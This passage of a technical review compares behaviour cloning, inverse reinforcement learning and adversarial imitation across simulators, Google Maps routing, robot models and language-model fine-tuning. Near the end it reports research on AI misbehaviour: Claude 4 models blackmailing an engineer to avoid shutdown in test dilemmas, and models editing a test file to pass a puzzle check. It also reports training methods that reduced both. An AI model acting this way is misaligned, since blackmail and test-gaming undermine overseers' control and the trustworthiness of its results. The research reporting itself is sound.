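MaxEnt IRL could not run on the larger tasks, where cloning did either very well or very badly. Cloning matched the expert at judging which half of a list of 50 numbers had the larger sum, which most other methods did not, and at reaching nearby goals on a large grid. But it did little better than random at following a curve with continuous movements, and it failed to sort four numbers by swapping them. Freire and colleagues suggest that cloning generalises less well to new states because, unlike reward learning, it has no built-in tendency towards goal-directed behaviour.

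Differences in software may also explain part of cloning's failure on the curve task. The cloning program came from the same library as a version of GAIL that also failed on that task, while two other versions of GAIL succeeded. Cloning's failure at sorting fits the conjecture better, because the adversarial methods generally made reasonable progress there.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The amount of practice needed has clearly fallen a long way since 2016, and Humanoid is still the best example. Ho and Ermon used 75 million steps of practice there. The model-based method MB-AIL, which nearly matched the expert on Humanoid while cloning failed, needed about 90,000. Li and colleagues compare this with about 220,000 for OPT-AIL, a recent adversarial method that does not learn a model. At 50 decisions a second, going from 75 million steps to 90,000 would cut practice from 17 days of movement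 to half an hour. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different demonstrations and their experts reached different scores.

Some recent methods use a discriminator to improve cloning instead of to provide a reward. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, combine expert demonstrations with a larger collection of unknown quality. Their discriminator estimates which collection each pair came from, and the cloning loss weights each pair by D / (1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. A pair with D = 0.1 counts one ninth as much as a pair with D = 0.5. The policy trains on a wider range of states without copying all the mistakes in them, and training needs no reinforcement learning. The method coped better than their baselines when they added noise to the simulator at deployment, which is an external shift.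 It can also keep learning during use when it detects unfamiliar states.

Most of these benchmarks give the learner exact positions and speeds, whereas a real car or robot often has to work from camera images. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) compares cloning with DRIL in a racing game where the learner receives only images. DRIL trains five cloned policies, then rewards a learner for staying where the five roughly agree. It has no discriminator, so it is not adversarial, but like adversarial methods it has the learner practise on a learned reward.

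The table shows the best average score in each group when policies sample their actions. Expert A often issued commands beyond the car's limits, which the simulator cut off, while expert B always stayed within them. Expert A averaged 897 and expert B averaged 913.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Best DRIL policy during training | DRIL policy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from expert A | 216 | 348 | 143 |
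| 1 from expert B | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| 20 from expert A | 758 | 802 | 241 |
| 20 from expert B | 794 | 738 | 267 |

With 20 demonstrations, cloning from images came fairly close to the experts, and practice added little even at its best. With one demonstration, practice helped considerably for a while. The benefit was far larger in a preliminary check on the Atari game Breakout, where cloning from one demonstration scored 5 and DRIL scored 355 (300 counts as expert play). The racing results come from one training run per setting, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

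### Choosing policies by the true reward

Simulators offer artificial conditions that help the methods in different ways. Cloning benefits when the expert's policy can be represented by a network similar to the expert's own, as in Foster and colleagues' horizon experiments. Adversarial methods benefit from being able to restart the simulator at will. They also gain more from access to the true reward, which researchers routinely use to choose settings and decide which policy to keep.

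*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* chose the settings of every method by average true reward, taking the best of ten evaluations in each training run. The strong adversarial results of Orsini and colleagues also came from configurations that scored well on the true reward. Outside a simulator, anyone who had that reward could train on it directly and might not need demonstrations. In the bimanual comparison, other settings did about as well as the chosen ones for methods based on cloning, so those methods would have performed only slightly worse if the researchers had been forced to guess.

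In the racing game, Petrazzini and Antonelo found the best DRIL policies by tracking the true score during training and saving the policy whenever its average over the last ten runs reached a new high. Without that score, an engineer who let training run to its planned end would have kept a policy from the last column of the table. In three of the four cases, that policy was worse than the cloned one, and with 20 demonstrations it scored about a third as much. An engineer can use held-out demonstrations to decide when to stop training a cloned policy, although a low error on them doesn't guarantee good driving. For policies that improve through practice, Petrazzini and Antonelo list a stopping rule that doesn't use the true reward as future work.

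## What deployed systems show

Outside a simulator, nobody can score a policy by its true reward, so companies count what they can observe, such as how often a suggested route matches the one the driver took or how often a robot finishes packing a box.

### MaxEnt IRL in Google Maps

The 2008 taxi study covered 300,000 road segments around one city. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, extended the approach to the whole world, with 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips people took with the app's navigation on, and tested on 10 million trips from other dates. The average drive was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 road segments.

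A suggested route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The baseline, which chose the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, was correct for 42.8% of drives worldwide. The learned reward raised this to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of 24.1%, but that test covered only nine metropolitan areas.

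The improvement looks smaller on other measures, with the average overlap between suggested and actual drives rising only from 69.1% to 72.1%. Some recorded drivers were probably following the app's existing suggestions, which would favour the method that produced those suggestions.

Training on the whole world took a lot of compute, so Barnes and colleagues first compared algorithms in the nine areas. The table shows how often each algorithm matched the traveller's route exactly.

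| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| MaxEnt IRL, weighted sum of features | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| MaxEnt IRL, neural network plus a parameter per road | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Their new algorithm, same reward | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the richer reward. It combines a neural network, which scores roads by features such as travel time and surface, with a separate parameter for every road segment. The worldwide version has 360 million parameters. The new algorithm's main advantage was speed. For driving, it beat MaxEnt IRL by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

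### Fitting the world's roads into the algorithm

The data for the world's road network would not fit in the fast memory of the chips that train such models. Barnes and colleagues therefore divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. These rewards reflected local habits, and a reward trained on one region performed worse in another.

They also made each region's graph smaller. The program stores a region as a table with one row per road segment and one column per possible turn, so a few junctions with many exits leave most of the table empty. Splitting those junctions into several simpler ones removes the empty columns. A road with only one way out offers the driver no choice, so the program can merge it with the next road. Together, these changes made training 2.7 times faster and left accuracy almost unchanged.

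Better starting values saved more time, making training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy. The backward pass normally begins with a useful value only at the destination and spreads it outwards by one road segment per step, so a trip of 100 segments needs at least 100 steps before the starting point has a useful value. Barnes and colleagues instead began by giving each segment the reward of the best route from it to the destination, which a standard shortest-path search finds quickly. The program still has to run the backward pass to count the alternative routes, but it starts closer to the final values.

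MaxEnt IRL assumes that a driver weighs up every possible route to the destination. Barnes and colleagues' new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, assumes that the driver does this only for the next few decisions and takes the single best route after that. With this planning horizon set to 10 decisions, training was 70% faster than with MaxEnt IRL and the routes were slightly better. They suggest that people may plan this way, by considering all the nearby options and approximating the rest, but they did not test that explanation separately.

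Even with these savings, the final model took 1.4 GPU-years, the work of one graphics chip running for about 17 months.

MaxEnt IRL also had a problem that more computing power would not solve. The loss sometimes jumped suddenly when the rewards came close to zero. In this system every road has a negative reward, or cost, and a driver may in principle go round in circles. Suppose each segment leads to two others and costs c. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n segments, each with a weight of e^(−cn), so their total weight is

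(2e^(−c))ⁿ

If c is greater than ln 2, or about 0.69, this total shrinks as n grows, so very long detours hardly matter. If c is smaller, the total grows without limit, and the model predicts that drivers will never arrive, which makes the loss infinite. Barnes and colleagues proved the general condition for real road networks, which depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponentiated rewards. They avoided the failure by carefully choosing the starting point, learning rates and stopping conditions. MaxEnt IRL can therefore need more tuning than one would expect from its convex objective. Their own algorithm avoids this problem because it considers alternatives for only a fixed number of decisions.

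### Why Google learned a reward

The correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. A table of policies would therefore need a separate copy for each destination, or 200 million copies for this map. A table of rewards needs only one number for each turn, because a narrow road gets the same penalty whether the driver is going to the airport or the beach.

A neural network that takes the destination as an input would avoid the copies, but it would have to run at every junction of every requested route. Barnes and colleagues considered this too slow for many online services. With a reward, the company can score every road once, store the scores, and use a fast search to find the best route. This practical advantage holds even if the reward does not explain why people drive as they do.

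The reward also helped find errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private. The road had a gate that was never closed, but the hand-tuned penalties sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Many drivers used the road anyway, so training gave that segment a large positive correction. In Spokane, the map wrongly listed a road as drivable, and training gave that segment a large negative correction. Barnes and colleagues found both errors by looking for the largest corrections in each area.

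Such a correction resembles the commuter's highway bonus. It shows that drivers favour a road more than its features predict, but someone had to check the map to find the gate. It also cannot help with a road that has no recorded trips, or with a new city.

The study shows that MaxEnt IRL can scale, but on a problem that suits the method unusually well. As in the taxi study, the map supplied the environment model, and 200 million states is far fewer than a robot like Walker2d would need. Barnes and colleagues did not use behaviour cloning or GAIL as baselines. They explained why a policy would be inconvenient to serve but did not measure whether one would choose better routes.

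### Robot models trained by cloning

Robotics companies mostly start from behaviour cloning. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes laboratories that train a policy to imitate as much data as they can collect, then refine it with DAgger-style corrections. The resulting vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model from Physical Intelligence. It combines a four-billion-parameter language model that can also interpret images with an 860-million-parameter network that produces the movements. Its training data included tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The model outputs 50 actions a second, and at that rate 10,000 hours would contain 1.8 billion actions, whereas the largest experiment in the 2016 GAIL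 benchmark used about 12,000.

More data seems to help at this scale. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) presents a model trained on about 20,000 hours of data from nine types of robot. Its success on new tasks rose steadily as the data increased from 3,000 hours to the full amount.

Recording a person who operates a robot remotely is slow and expensive, so some companies record people working without a robot. According to Digitec's *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels*, Generalist AI collected more than half a million hours of recordings from people who wore sensor-equipped grippers while they worked. The company trained the base version of its model GEN-1 on such recordings, without any robot data. Digitec reports that one hour of data from a particular robot was then enough to adapt the model, and that the company claims 99% success on repetitive jobs such as folding boxes. That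 figure does not measure behaviour cloning alone, because the later training steps included reinforcement learning and human guidance, according to The Robot Report.

### What companies add to cloning

Many of these models output actions in chunks, which limits how often a policy can react to its own errors. The policies trained in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generally predicted about a second of movement at a time. A job such as packing a phone with its accessories takes two to three minutes, or about 3,500 recorded steps. If the robot carries out each chunk in full, it makes only about 120 decisions.

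Chunks alone did not make these policies reliable. Yu and colleagues measured average success on five tabletop jobs after each stage of training:

| Training so far | Average success |
|---|---|
| Cloning from human demonstrations | 36.3% |
| Plus human corrections | 81.0% |
| Plus the robots' own successful runs | 97.3% |

Each average covers 120 trials per job, on two robots that had supplied no training data. In the second stage, people watched the robots work and took over when something went wrong, and the policy trained on those corrections. The large improvement is what one would expect if policy-induced shift were the main problem, but this stage also added more data from more robots, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of that shift.

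In the final stage, people only reset the scene and marked each run as a success or a failure. The policy cloned actions from the successful runs. Whenever a run failed, the program searched the successful ones for similar moments and trained on those more often. On phone packing with 16 robots, the full method raised success from 79.2% to 86.7%, but cloning the successful runs without the search lowered it to 64.2%. With 96 robots, the full method reached 98.3%.

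Human operators who controlled the same robots succeeded on about 81% of trials, almost exactly the average for the policies trained with corrections. The robots could surpass the operators in the final stage because the policy by then copied only runs that someone had marked as successful, instead of everything its expert did.

Amin and colleagues train on failures as well. They train a second network to predict how many steps remain before a job is complete, with a very low value for runs that fail. They label an action "positive" if it improves on the prediction by enough and "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on all the data by supervised learning, with the label as an extra input. In deployment, the policy always receives the label "positive", so it produces the kind of action that led to better results.

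This more than doubled the number of espressos made and varied laundry items folded per hour and roughly halved the failures, compared with a version that had only demonstrations for the task. Success rates exceeded 90% on every job except the varied laundry. Assembling cardboard boxes took two rounds of practice, each with 600 unassisted runs and 360 with human corrections. In a separate test with a strict definition of a well-folded T-shirt, the robot reached 97% without any corrections.

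Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would have been enough. Taking control interrupts the robot, and even skilled operators correct it inconsistently and cannot easily teach it to work faster. Such corrections are worse than those DAgger's guarantees assume.

Both projects therefore depend on a person judging whether each run succeeded, which is information that none of the three imitation methods receives. This judgement acts as a simple reward that the companies add by hand instead of inferring one from demonstrations. Such a reward is easy to supply for packing a box, where anyone can check the result, but much harder for driving politely.

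Reinforcement learning can also improve a policy trained on very few demonstrations. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a policy cloned from 40 to 200 demonstrations per task succeeded in 43.4% of real-robot trials. After reinforcement learning with feedback from a learned world model, it succeeded in 75.1%.

Once reinforcement learning has produced good data, developers can sometimes go back to a cloned model. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes π0.7, a single model that performs as well as the company's earlier specialists, each trained on one job by reinforcement learning. π0.7 can learn from slow and failed attempts because its training data includes labels for speed and quality. It also handled one external shift, folding T-shirts with 80% success on a robot arm for which the company had no folding data. Experienced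 human operators did about as well on their first try with that arm.

Vedder argues that people cannot keep correcting robots by hand for every new task, and that robots will have to learn more through reinforcement learning. He expects most of this training to take place in simulators based on real scenes. Robotics companies would then depend more on simulators, which behaviour cloning let them avoid.

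### Adversarial imitation in animation, robots and traffic

Adversarial imitation has been most useful to people who already have a simulator. In character animation, *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) trains a discriminator to compare a simulated character's movements with motion-capture clips. The discriminator's output rewards natural movement, while a separate hand-written reward specifies the task, such as walking to a target. The character learns in the same kind of simulated world where it will later appear, so its environment changes little between training and deployment.

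Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) applied adversarial imitation learning to a four-legged robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. Their demonstration was 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd. Behaviour cloning could not have used this recording directly, because it contains the dog's movements but no motor commands for a robot to copy. The discriminator needs only the movements, and the policy learned suitable commands by trial and error in simulation before it controlled the real robot.

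Developers of self-driving cars test their software in simulated traffic, where the other road users must behave realistically. Igl, Kim and colleagues (2022) at Waymo used adversarial training to produce this behaviour in *Symphony*. During simulation, the program also generates several possible continuations of a scene and discards those that the discriminator scores as unrealistic. The interaction that adversarial training requires takes place in a driving simulator built from recorded traffic, so collisions harm no one.

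In the animation and robot examples, the discriminator supplies only part of the reward, so their success does not show that demonstrations alone would have been enough. Neither Amin and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues trained a discriminator, although their robots practised extensively. A success label probably suits their tasks better than a discriminator, because a person can see at a glance whether a box is closed, and the meaning of the label does not change as the policy improves.

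### Driving with and without practice

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), also at Waymo, tested whether adding reinforcement learning improves a driving policy that already has many demonstrations to imitate. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, they trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. One policy only imitated the recorded drivers, while another also used reinforcement learning in simulation, with a simple reward that discouraged collisions and leaving the road.

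Imitation did well in test scenes where a collision was unlikely, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the scenes where a collision was most likely, adding a safety reward to imitation reduced failures by more than 38%. This fits the theory, since ordinary driving data contains few near-collisions and so few examples of how to escape one. But engineers wrote the safety reward, so the result supports adding a known goal to imitation and doesn't show that a reward learned from the demonstrations would have helped as much.

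Several of the same researchers later applied this combination to simulated road users. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate recorded traffic, then refined it by reinforcement learning. The refined model had fewer collisions and a better overall score on Waymo's public benchmark. Adversarial imitation and imitation followed by reinforcement learning are now both used to model realistic traffic, and both involve training in a simulator.

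General robot models also control vehicles at commercial sites. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader in Utah filling a dump truck with nobody in the cab. The announcement does not report a failure rate or how often a person has to intervene.

### Developers' results and rivals' results

A company's choice of cloning is evidence that cloning is good enough for its product and convenient to use, but it does not show that GAIL would produce a worse policy from the same demonstrations. Cloning is especially convenient to sell. Customers of Physical Intelligence upload demonstrations, receive a trained model, test it on their own robots and use the failures to decide what to record next. One customer had a robot smoothing the edges of metal parts after four days. An adversarial service would also need a simulator of each customer's kitchen or factory,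 or many hours of practice on the customer's robot.

Companies also choose which results to publish. Researchers with competing models have tested π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on real robots and reported much lower success rates than the company's best figures for its newer models. It succeeded in 69.6% of trials in *GlanceWAM* (2026), 65.0% in *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026), 61.4% in *Achieve What You Imagined* and 36.4% in *LM-X* (2026). These researchers had reason to prefer low scores for π0.5, and their own model came first in all four cases. They also adapted π0.5 with relatively little data, such as 50 demonstrations per task in *GlanceWAM*. This wide range still shows that a model's success rate depends heavily on the task and the amount of adaptation.

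There is no common test to settle the matter. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* points out that each team chooses its own conditions and definition of success. The wording of the instructions can also decide the result. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that π0.7 succeeded at an unfamiliar air fryer task 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time when people guided it through the steps.

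## What studies of language models show: supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning

Language-model developers, like robotics companies, usually start with cloning and add practice later. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they continue the same kind of training on example answers to prompts, written by people or by a stronger model.

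### Tokens as actions

The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each token in its vocabulary. An answer of 500 tokens has a horizon of 500. Over the N answer tokens in the training data, SFT minimises

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is token number t of the example answer. This is the log loss of behaviour cloning with the state written out in full.

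During supervised fine-tuning, the state always contains the expert's earlier tokens, but when the model generates text, the state contains the model's own. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes this as a mismatch between training and use. The same policy-induced shift affects a driving policy trained by behaviour cloning.

Foster and colleagues' log-loss theorem for behaviour cloning can apply to supervised fine-tuning, provided the model can represent the policy of whoever wrote the examples. In their text experiment, however, the loss still rose with length. The exponential growth of errors proved for continuous actions does not apply to fine-tuning, because tokens come from a finite set.

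One can also treat the whole answer as a single action. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, consider this more useful because any reward usually comes only at the end. The SFT loss on an answer is the same either way, since the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. But the horizon is then 1, so a theorem about horizons cannot describe any drift within that single action.

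### How writing differs from driving

Exact MaxEnt IRL requires a model of the environment, which is already known in text generation because appending a token has a deterministic result. However, there are too many states for the method to be practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Adversarial methods benefit much more from the known environment, because the learner can practise using only computation, without a simulator, and can restart from any half-finished answer. The environment is no longer fully known once the state includes a user's replies or the output of a software tool, which the language model cannot predict exactly.

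The starting policy is also much better than in the robot benchmarks, where the small networks had no training at the start. A pretrained model already writes fluent text and may already be able to do the task. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on worked answers to mathematics problems. It solved 44.2% of the test problems before SFT and 42.3% afterwards, a difference within the margin of error.

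Part of the reason may be that demonstrations often leave out how the expert found the answer. Many different lines of reasoning can lead to one answer, and the exact likelihood of that answer is a sum over all of them, which nobody can compute. Cai and colleagues had the model write a rationale for each expert answer before fine-tuning, then fine-tuned it on both. This raised accuracy on the mathematics problems to 48.6%. But on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a smaller model trained this way solved only 12.5%, compared with 40.7% after plain SFT.

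A language model can recover from a mistake in its text if it is allowed to write a correction. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a worker who earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for 5 hours of overtime, or $460 in total. If the model writes 2.2 instead of 1.2, correct arithmetic from there on gives $510. The model cannot delete the token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. In the terms of the DAgger bound, recovering from one wrong action then takes a few extra tokens. However, polished example answers rarely contain corrections, so SFT on them gives a model little practice in making them, and a format that allows only the final answer rules them out.

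### Drift in a model's own output

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) describe what looks like drift in story writing. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on 25,000 popular stories posted on Reddit. Its stories then resembled human ones on the surface but lost coherence and got stuck in repetitive loops. Compared with the original model's stories, they were preferred to human stories less often by a judging model, and they were further from human writing in features such as tone and pacing.

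Damani and colleagues suggest that small errors compounded. The loops would then resemble the car that keeps braking because it has just braked. Once a story contains the same sentence twice, the model is in a state human authors almost never reach, and the demonstrations do not show how to get out of it. But Damani and colleagues did not test this explanation, and loops can have other causes, such as the method used to pick tokens from the model's probabilities. One could test the explanation by having the model continue human stories cut off at different points. If compounding errors are the cause, loops should become more common as the model's own text makes up more of the story so far.

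Damani and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned model further, using a discriminator on stories the model wrote itself. Its stories stayed close to the human distribution and did slightly better with the judge. This would be expected if training a model on its own output corrects drift, but the discriminator also changed the training objective.

In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. Cai and colleagues found that SFT accuracy stayed at 40.7% however many tokens the model could use. A model trained adversarially on the same demonstrations learned to try a combination and backtrack when the result was too high. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. So a model can learn to recover from errors in text. The comparison does not isolate drift, because SFT trained the model only on final answers, without the intermediate steps where it could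 detect an error.

### New kinds of prompt

A model can also fail because a prompt is unlike those in its training data (external shift). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In fictional ethical dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their safety training was almost entirely chat, but in the tests they acted on their own using software tools.

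Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to those in three tests of misbehaviour. Before this training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests. SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted a very similar temptation lowered this only to 15%. Training on new answers that discussed the ethical reasons for the choice lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

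Examples in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice worked better. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best on the overall measure of misbehaviour in an audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step of rewriting each answer to fit the company's written principles for Claude, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

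These results are not good evidence against cloning in particular, because Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. This suggests that the choice of examples limited what the model learned. They also found that the advice generalised well, probably because it taught ethical reasoning along with the right answers. A written demonstration can include the reasons for an action, which a recording of someone steering does not show. Cloning then copies the reasons too, without inferring a reward.

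### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

Li, Vu and colleagues argue that SFT already learns a reward. They prove that it is a special case of IQ-Learn, which derives both a policy and a reward from one set of action values Q. With no discounting and no penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn maximises the following quantity, averaged over the expert's answers:

Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₁)

Here V is the soft value from the backward pass of MaxEnt IRL, and it is zero once the answer ends. Every state after the first appears once in the sum as a next state, and the last term supplies the first state. One can therefore pair each Q with the V of its own state:

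Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood that SFT maximises. A language model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, can serve as Q. The implied reward for a token is then Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁).

Suppose an answer has two tokens, with logits of 1.5 and 1.2 and soft values of 2 before the first token and 1.5 before the second. The log-probabilities are −0.5 and −0.3, and the implied rewards are 0 and 1.2. Adding 1 to every logit at the second position raises the soft value there to 2.5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the implied rewards become −1 and 2.2. The SFT loss is the same in both cases, so the demonstrations cannot determine whether the first token was neutral or bad. The same shaping ambiguity affects every reward inferred from behaviour in a single environment.

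The equivalence also gives SFT none of the advantages of inverse reinforcement learning. The proof omits the penalty on large rewards, which is the only difference between IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning when neither can interact with the environment. Li, Vu and colleagues prove separately that the error in the reward is bounded by the error in the policy's visitation frequencies, but their theorem requires a strongly convex penalty, so it doesn't apply to the version of IQ-Learn that is equivalent to SFT.

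Their experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then continued with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reward for each token was its log-probability under the finished SFT model minus its log-probability under a copy saved halfway through SFT. A judging model preferred the answers produced after reinforcement learning to the SFT model's answers 55% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. In the overtime problem, this reward was low for the wrong digit in 2.2 and changed little for most other tokens.

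Without the copy from halfway through SFT, the finished model's log-probabilities were a poor reward, with win rates of only 40% to 51%. Like the discriminator reward log D, log-probabilities are never positive, so short answers score best. The useful signal therefore came from what changed during the second half of SFT.

### When many answers are correct

A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, and a user needs only one. For such problems, Joshi and colleagues assume only that the rule for correctness belongs to a small class. The usual guarantee for likelihood training instead assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a small class, which means modelling the expert's habits of wording as well as what makes an answer correct.

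Likelihood training can then fail completely. Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B, and the learner considers two rules, one under which only A is correct and one under which both are. The first rule is true, so the expert always answers A, but the demonstrations fit both rules. If the learner may choose any policy that gives correct answers under either rule, it can choose one that answers A on the questions it has seen and B on all others. This policy has the highest possible likelihood but can be wrong on almost every question. A policy that always answers A has the same likelihood, so maximising likelihood does not favour the correct policy.

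Restricting the learner to policies that choose evenly among the answers a rule accepts does not solve the problem. For example, a question might have 11 correct phrasings, of which the expert always uses the first. The policy for the true rule gives that phrasing a probability of 1/11, while the policy for a false rule that accepts it and nine wrong answers gives it 1/10. Likelihood training therefore selects the false rule, and nine in ten of the learner's answers are wrong, however many demonstrations there are.

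Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that keeps a weight for every candidate rule and gives the answer that is correct under the rules with the most total weight. After each demonstration, it discards the rules under which the expert's answer is wrong and doubles the weight of any remaining rule under which its own answer is wrong. It does this without feedback on whether its own answer was right. If the expert is always correct, the learner makes at most log₂ W mistakes for W candidate rules, which is fewer than 20 for a million rules.

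Nobody could store a weight for every reward a neural network can represent, so this method is not a practical replacement for SFT. The failures are also worst cases for particular policy classes, and real networks tend to treat similar questions alike. When the expert's policy belongs to a small class, likelihood training is as good as any method. Still, the result supports learning a reward when correctness is simple but there are many ways to be correct. The comparison of demonstration counts for cloning and adversarial imitation shows the same trade-off.

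### Discriminators for text

Inverse reinforcement learning has a short history in language models. As Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) recount in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wulfmeier and others studied it in 2024 as a scalable alternative to likelihood training. In the same year, Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator to distinguish a model's answers before SFT from its answers afterwards, then used it to pick the best of several sampled answers. More recent methods are much closer to GAIL because they retrain the discriminator as the model improves, which Sun and van der Schaar did not do.

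Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, uses one language model as both the policy and the discriminator, which they call a critic. The critic reads an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning rewards the critic for identifying the expert's answer and rewards the policy when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. In an earlier version, the critic judged one answer at a time. As the policy's answers approached the expert's, the critic's accuracy fell to chance, which made the rewards random and the training unstable.

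The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For poetry, it gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model's poem beat an expert's, with GPT-5 as the judge. The last column is for reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers, which is not available for poetry.

| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
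| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO beat SFT on every task using the same demonstrations. After training, the smaller model's critic was also used to choose among 16 of the policy's answers to each mathematics problem in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. Unlike GAIL's discriminator once training has converged, a critic that compares answers can still rank the policy's good attempts above its bad ones.

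RARO's gains depended on several stabilising techniques. On the smaller mathematics model, accuracy fell to 35.9% without the critic's reasoning and to 35.4% without the store of past answers, both close to the 35.7% that SFT alone reached. RARO also needs much more computation than SFT, because the model must write each practice answer, with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, and then judge it.

Damani and colleagues' method, VARL, combines a discriminator with a checker. An answer that fails the check gets no reward, and one that passes gets a reward equal to the discriminator's estimate of how likely it is that a person wrote it. In their program-repair task, people had usually made small changes. Training with the checker alone taught the model to rewrite programs from scratch. VARL raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65% while keeping changes about as small as people's. With the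 discriminator alone, changes stayed small but accuracy did not improve.

RARO did improve accuracy without a checker, which may be because its critic could recognise a correct answer better than VARL's discriminator could. RARO's critic reasons before it decides and has a correct answer to compare with. VARL's discriminator outputs a single probability for a single program, and could learn that human repairs are short without learning to recognise working code. RARO's accuracy dropped when its critic did not reason, which fits this explanation.

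VARL also helped when the checker was faulty. In a version of Countdown, the model could pass by editing the test file instead of solving the puzzle. Models trained with this checker after SFT cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Models trained with VARL cheated about 1% of the time, although a tenth of their demonstrations contained cheating. Cheating increased early in VARL training, then declined, probably because the discriminator had learned to treat it as a sign that the model had produced the output.

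### PARED and its readable reward

Wiliński and colleagues wanted a reward that a person could inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five measures of topic, and length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, with only 44 weights and a constant. The reward is log D.

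The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which answered each prompt once for an adult and once for a child. The learner was an instruction-tuned model with three billion parameters. The table shows how often a judging model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Each figure covers 400 prompts per audience and excludes ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
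|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, training on the adversarial reward alone did worse than SFT, but adding it after SFT gave the best result. With 500 demonstrations, the adversarial reward alone did better than SFT, and starting from the SFT model made almost no difference. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rates for 4,000 demonstrations to about 74% for SFT, 67% for the adversarial reward alone and 81% for both, but the order stays the same.

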